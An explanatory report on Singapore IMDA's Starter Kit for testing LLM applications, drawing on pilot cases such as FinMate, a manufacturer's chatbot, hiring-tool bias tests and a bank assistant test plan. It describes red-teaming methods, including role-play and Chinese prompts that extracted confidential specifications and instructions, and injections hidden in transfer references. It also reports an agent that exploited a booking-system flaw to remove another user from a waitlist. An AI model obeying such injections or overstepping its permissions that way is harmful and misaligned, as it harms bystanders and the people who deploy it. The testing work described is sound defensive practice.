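Tookitaki, a Singaporean company, sells financial institutions an assistant called FinMate, which summarises alerts about possible money laundering for investigators. An investigator who relies on a wrong amount or date in a summary may clear a criminal or report an innocent customer.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes how the testing firm Resaro checked the summaries. Resaro used 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 to which it had added realistic errors, such as missing values and contradictory figures. It established the correct facts for each case, had a language model extract the facts stated in FinMate's summary, and compared the two lists, concentrating on amounts, dates, names and critical instructions.

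Two measures come out of such a comparison:

precision = correct facts in the summary ÷ all facts in the summary

completeness = correct facts in the summary ÷ all facts it should contain

Suppose a case has ten important facts, and the summary states eight facts, of which seven are correct. Its precision is 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5 percent, and its completeness is 70 percent. Resaro used precision to detect hallucination, but a summary can have perfect precision and still leave out the one suspicious transfer. The AI Verify Foundation's listed measures for FinMate also include completeness, which it calls recall.

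Resaro introduced the kinds of errors that happen by accident. A money launderer could also cause errors on purpose, for instance by writing instructions to the model in the reference line of a bank transfer. If an assistant reads those lines, its owner also needs to test for indirect prompt injection, even if the summaries are accurate.

### A manufacturer's chatbot: data leakage

A global high-tech manufacturer's chatbot used confidential documents to answer employees' questions about the company's products. The main worry was that someone could get the chatbot to reveal product specifications or its system instructions. The testing firm Vulcan tried to extract both, in English and Chinese, using invented scenarios and prompts based on the manufacturer's list of threats. A language model scored the answers, and people reviewed those with specialised terms.

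Safeguards that held in English could fail in Chinese, so an English-only scan could have missed the problem. Role-play was the most effective attack. Vulcan also found that retrieval made the chatbot's answers more relevant but gave it more confidential material to leak. Vulcan recommended removing sensitive details from documents before the chatbot could search them, and checking that employees could reach only those they were allowed to see.

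IMDA reports no leakage rates for this test, but the difference between the languages still gives the manufacturer something specific to fix.

### The five risks in the Starter Kit

IMDA drew on the pilot for its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines. The 2025 draft covered four risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. Consultation on the draft ran until 25 June 2025, according to the Foundation's *Resource Library*. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, added bias in decision making. IMDA explains that it did so because companies increasingly use generative AI for recommendations, which older kinds of model mostly made before.

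The table sorts the five risks by the kind of test they need, a classification that IMDA doesn't make.

| Risk | Recommended tests | Main measures | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions with known answers; questions outside the application's subject, which it should decline | Precision, completeness, support in the source | Evaluation |
| Bias in decision making | Comparing error rates between groups; changing one detail, as in the paired résumé tests | Gaps between groups; share of decisions that change | Evaluation |
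| Undesirable content | Prompts ranging from innocent to malicious; long conversations | Share of answers that break the rules; share of requests refused | Both |
| Data leakage | Requests for specific records; planted markers | Disclosure rate; number of messages needed | Both |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attacks typed by the user; attacks hidden in documents | Attack success rate; performance with and without an attack | Scanning |

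Testing for data leakage requires both kinds of test because an innocent question can also cause a leak, such as when the search component returns a page that the customer has no right to see. IMDA suggests counting how often an application tries to comply with an improper request, even if it fails. An assistant that invents an address when asked for a stranger's has leaked nothing, but it might give the real address next time.

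Undesirable content covers insults, hate and harmful stereotypes. IMDA treats these stereotypes separately from bias in decisions. It recommends MLCommons' AILuminate for general harms in a Western context, and also points to tests in Singapore's languages because a filter may miss local slang.

The result of a bias test can depend on the measure used. In the pilot, the firm Asenion tested a Taiwanese tool that scores job candidates. Asenion assigned identical interview answers to invented candidates of different sex and race, then applied the US four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80 percent of the reference group's. A tool that invited 62 percent of one group and 56 percent of another would pass, since 56 ÷ 62 is about 90 percent. In a paired test, that gap could still be clear evidence that the candidate's name changes the decision.

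The performance measures for attacks resemble MLCommons' resilience gap, but they measure how well the application does its own job. The bank could measure how many fees its assistant gets right in normal use and how many it gets right when a fraudster has planted a false page.

IMDA also warns that tests with adversarial prompts are only one part of cybersecurity, and refers readers to threat modelling and penetration testing for the rest.

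### How many questions, and what counts as a pass

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers suit a first look. If 50 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 6 percent, and with 200 prompts it could be about 1.5 percent. (The usual rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of prompts.)

The pass mark should be set before the test, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the result. For the worst failures, IMDA recommends "hard gates", where an application does not pass if it fails even once on a known test. Other pass marks can be comparative, such as requiring a new version to be at least as safe as the old one, or an application to be at least as safe as the model it uses.

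Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines both kinds of test. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 percent safe answers, but a single answer that could seriously mislead citizens warrants an investigation regardless of the overall score.

IMDA allows companies to relax a pass mark after the test if they document good reasons, such as a safeguard later in the process. That is sensible when a person actually checks every answer, but a company with a deadline could also use the rule to justify passing an application that had failed.

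### Testing inside the application

In a test of the final output, the tester gives the application a question and judges only the answer. This is the right way to estimate what customers will experience. To find the cause of a failure, testers usually have to examine the steps between the question and the answer, much as OWASP's four phases separate the model from the parts around it.

At Changi General Hospital, a language model reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends a schedule of follow-up examinations based on medical guidelines. The testing firm Softserve first tested the final summary and recommendation, then added two tests described by the AI Verify Foundation. One compared the extracted facts with those an expert had found. The other fed the extracted facts into the decision tree behind the guidelines and checked the resulting recommendation. Both tests used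 ordinary scripts instead of a language model to evaluate the results.

Suppose a report mentions three polyps and the tool recommends the wrong follow-up date. If the tool extracted "two polyps", the extraction failed, but if it extracted "three", the mistake came later. The tool might also extract "two" and still recommend the right date, because two and three polyps lead to the same schedule. A test of the recommendation alone would miss this extraction error, which could produce a wrong date for another patient.

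The bank can trace its assistant's failures in a similar way:

| Failure in the output | What to inspect | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fee | The page that the search returned | If the page is wrong, repair the search; if it is right, look at the model or its instructions |
| Insult reaches a customer | The output filter's score | Whether the filter missed the insult or saw it and let it through |
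| Stranger's balance appears | The record of tool calls | Whether the tool supplied the balance or the model found it in a document |
| Innocent question refused | The assistant with and without each filter | Which filter, if any, caused the refusal |

The filter's score matters because the two possible causes need different fixes. If the filter blocks anything that scores above 0.70, a lower threshold would have caught an insult that scored 0.65. But the filter did not recognize an insult that scored 0.05, and a threshold low enough to catch it would block nearly everything.

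Access to an application's internals also helps people who simulate attacks. The firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages for WhatsApp users. The testers could refine their attacks because they knew how each step's output was passed to the next.

A correct result from an agent can conceal harm. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports on an agent in Australia that had to book a gym class for a user. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got her class might have passed the agent.

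IMDA published a separate starter kit for agents on 14 October 2026. It covers the tools an agent used, the information it read, the decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The bank's assistant can change customers' contact details, so it needs testing with both kits.

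### A test plan for the bank's assistant

The bank could combine the tests as follows. The sample sizes and pass marks are illustrative, and the bank would have to adjust them to the harm each failure could cause.

| Step | Test | Sample | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool permissions, without the model | Every tool, called with another customer's account number | The tool rejects every call |
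| 2 | Accuracy | 2,000 fee questions from chat records | At most 20 wrong answers |
| 3 | Needless refusals | 1,000 legitimate requests, half of them worded like attacks | At most 20 refusals |
| 4 | Bias | 1,000 pairs of questions about loans | The 95 percent range for the gap stays within 3 points either way |
| 5 | Undesirable content | 3,000 ordinary messages and 500 provocations | No demeaning answer to an ordinary message; at least 475 safe answers to provocations |
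| 6 | Data leakage | 1,000 requests for a dummy account's balance | No disclosure |
| 7 | Attacks | 1,000 attempts, half of them hidden in documents | No disclosure or unauthorised change; at most 20 lesser successes, each reviewed by a person |

The permissions come first because they are easy to check and fixing them may change how the assistant behaves. Accuracy comes before the attacks because the bank needs to know the normal error rate to tell whether a planted page raises it.

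The pass mark for accuracy is an error rate of 1 percent. With exactly 20 wrong answers, the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 percent. If the bank can't tolerate 1.5 percent, it needs a stricter mark or a larger sample.

The condition for bias is deliberately harder to meet than "no significant difference", because a small test could miss a real difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, only the customer with the local-sounding name gets the loan link in 35, and only the other customer gets it in 25. The gap is 1 percentage point with a margin of error of about 1.5, so the true gap is probably between −0.5 and 2.5 points, and the assistant passes. With the same rate of disagreement in only 100 pairs, the margin would be nearly 5 points and the assistant would fail for lack of evidence.

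To test for leakage, the testers can use the dummy balance of $48,213.77, a planted marker of the kind IMDA calls a canary phrase. Half of the requests should come from ordinary conversation. Even a thousand answers without a leak would be weaker evidence than the ownership check in step 1, because that check also stops attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The plan produces 10,500 answers, far more than most teams in the pilot collected. People can't read them all, but they can read every answer that an evaluator flags and a few hundred of the rest, chosen at random. A smaller company could begin with step 1 and about 200 cases for each remaining test, though a clean result from 200 cases proves little.

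IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after a significant change and running a smaller selection of tests at scheduled reviews. The bank would have to repeat every test if it changed the model. If its fees changed, it would repeat the accuracy test with an updated answer key, and if it added a tool, it would repeat at least steps 1, 6 and 7. Each round of attack tests needs new attacks as well as the old ones, which show whether a repair worked.

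### How an average can hide a leak

The plan has seven pass conditions, and a manager may prefer a single score. Take two imaginary versions of the assistant, with the percentage of acceptable results for each risk:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Bias (pairs treated alike) | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Undesirable content | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Data leakage | 80.0 | 100.0 |
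| Attacks resisted | 99.5 | 90.0 |
| **Average** | **95.2** | **95.0** |

Version A has the higher average and would meet a pass mark of 95 percent, yet it disclosed a stranger's balance in one request out of five. Version B makes more mistakes but disclosed nothing. The bank shouldn't release either version under the plan above, but releasing A would be much worse.

Pooling all the answers can hide the leak even more, because the largest test then counts most. If the bank asks 2,000 fee questions and the application answers 99 percent correctly, but half of 100 leakage attempts succeed, the pooled score is (1,980 + 50) ÷ 2,100, or 96.7 percent.

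### Stricter filters and refused customers

Suppose version B's attack results lead the bank to make its input filter stricter. The filter now stops more attacks, but it also stops more customers:

| | Old filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests refused per 1,000 | 5 | 40 |
| Customers refused per day, out of 10,000 | 50 | 400 |

A team that reran only the attacks would report an 80 percent improvement and miss the 350 extra customers a day who get no answer. Tests of harmful requests can't detect this problem, because the right response to those requests is usually to refuse. For instance, when the firm AIDX tested a Singaporean health chatbot, it scored answers on a five-point scale with full refusal at the safe end.

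IMDA therefore recommends a separate set of legitimate requests. It points to the XSTest benchmark, which includes 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about making one's wife "explode with laughter". The bank could write its own, such as "How do I kill a pending transfer?" At Changi Airport, the testers measured the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

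The stricter filter can also distort the accuracy test. If it blocks questions that the assistant would have got wrong, the error rate falls without any gain in knowledge, as with the chatbots that declined voting questions.

The refusals may also affect some customers more than others. An overall refusal rate of 4 percent could mean 2 percent for the four fifths of customers who write in English and 12 percent for the rest. So after changing a filter, the bank has to rerun the accuracy, refusal and bias tests along with the attacks.

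The trade-off can be small. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that block help with dangerous weapons. The filters cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, while refusals in a sample of real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had resisted attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests, and tuning the filters against both measures kept the increase in refusals small. The bank may find this harder because its customers and fraudsters both ask about accounts and transfers, whereas few innocent questions resemble a request for a chemical weapon.

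### From voluntary tests to formal requirements

Participants in the pilot wanted two testers to reach the same result on the same system, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Singapore has since begun to accredit testing firms. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* says assessors check a firm's services against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The first five firms, which Chee names as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, had all taken part in the pilot. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific skills, as AsiaOne reports, so a firm accredited to test for leaks isn't necessarily qualified to test for bias. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on the Starter Kit.

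Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes accuracy and security parts of one legal duty. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Their providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, so the bank's résumé tool would be covered, but an assistant that only explains fees probably wouldn't. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a company would need to check the consolidated law for the date now in force. A test plan based only on Article 15 would have gaps, because the Act deals with bias mainly in Article 10, on training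 data, and a system could be accurate, robust and secure and still insult its users.
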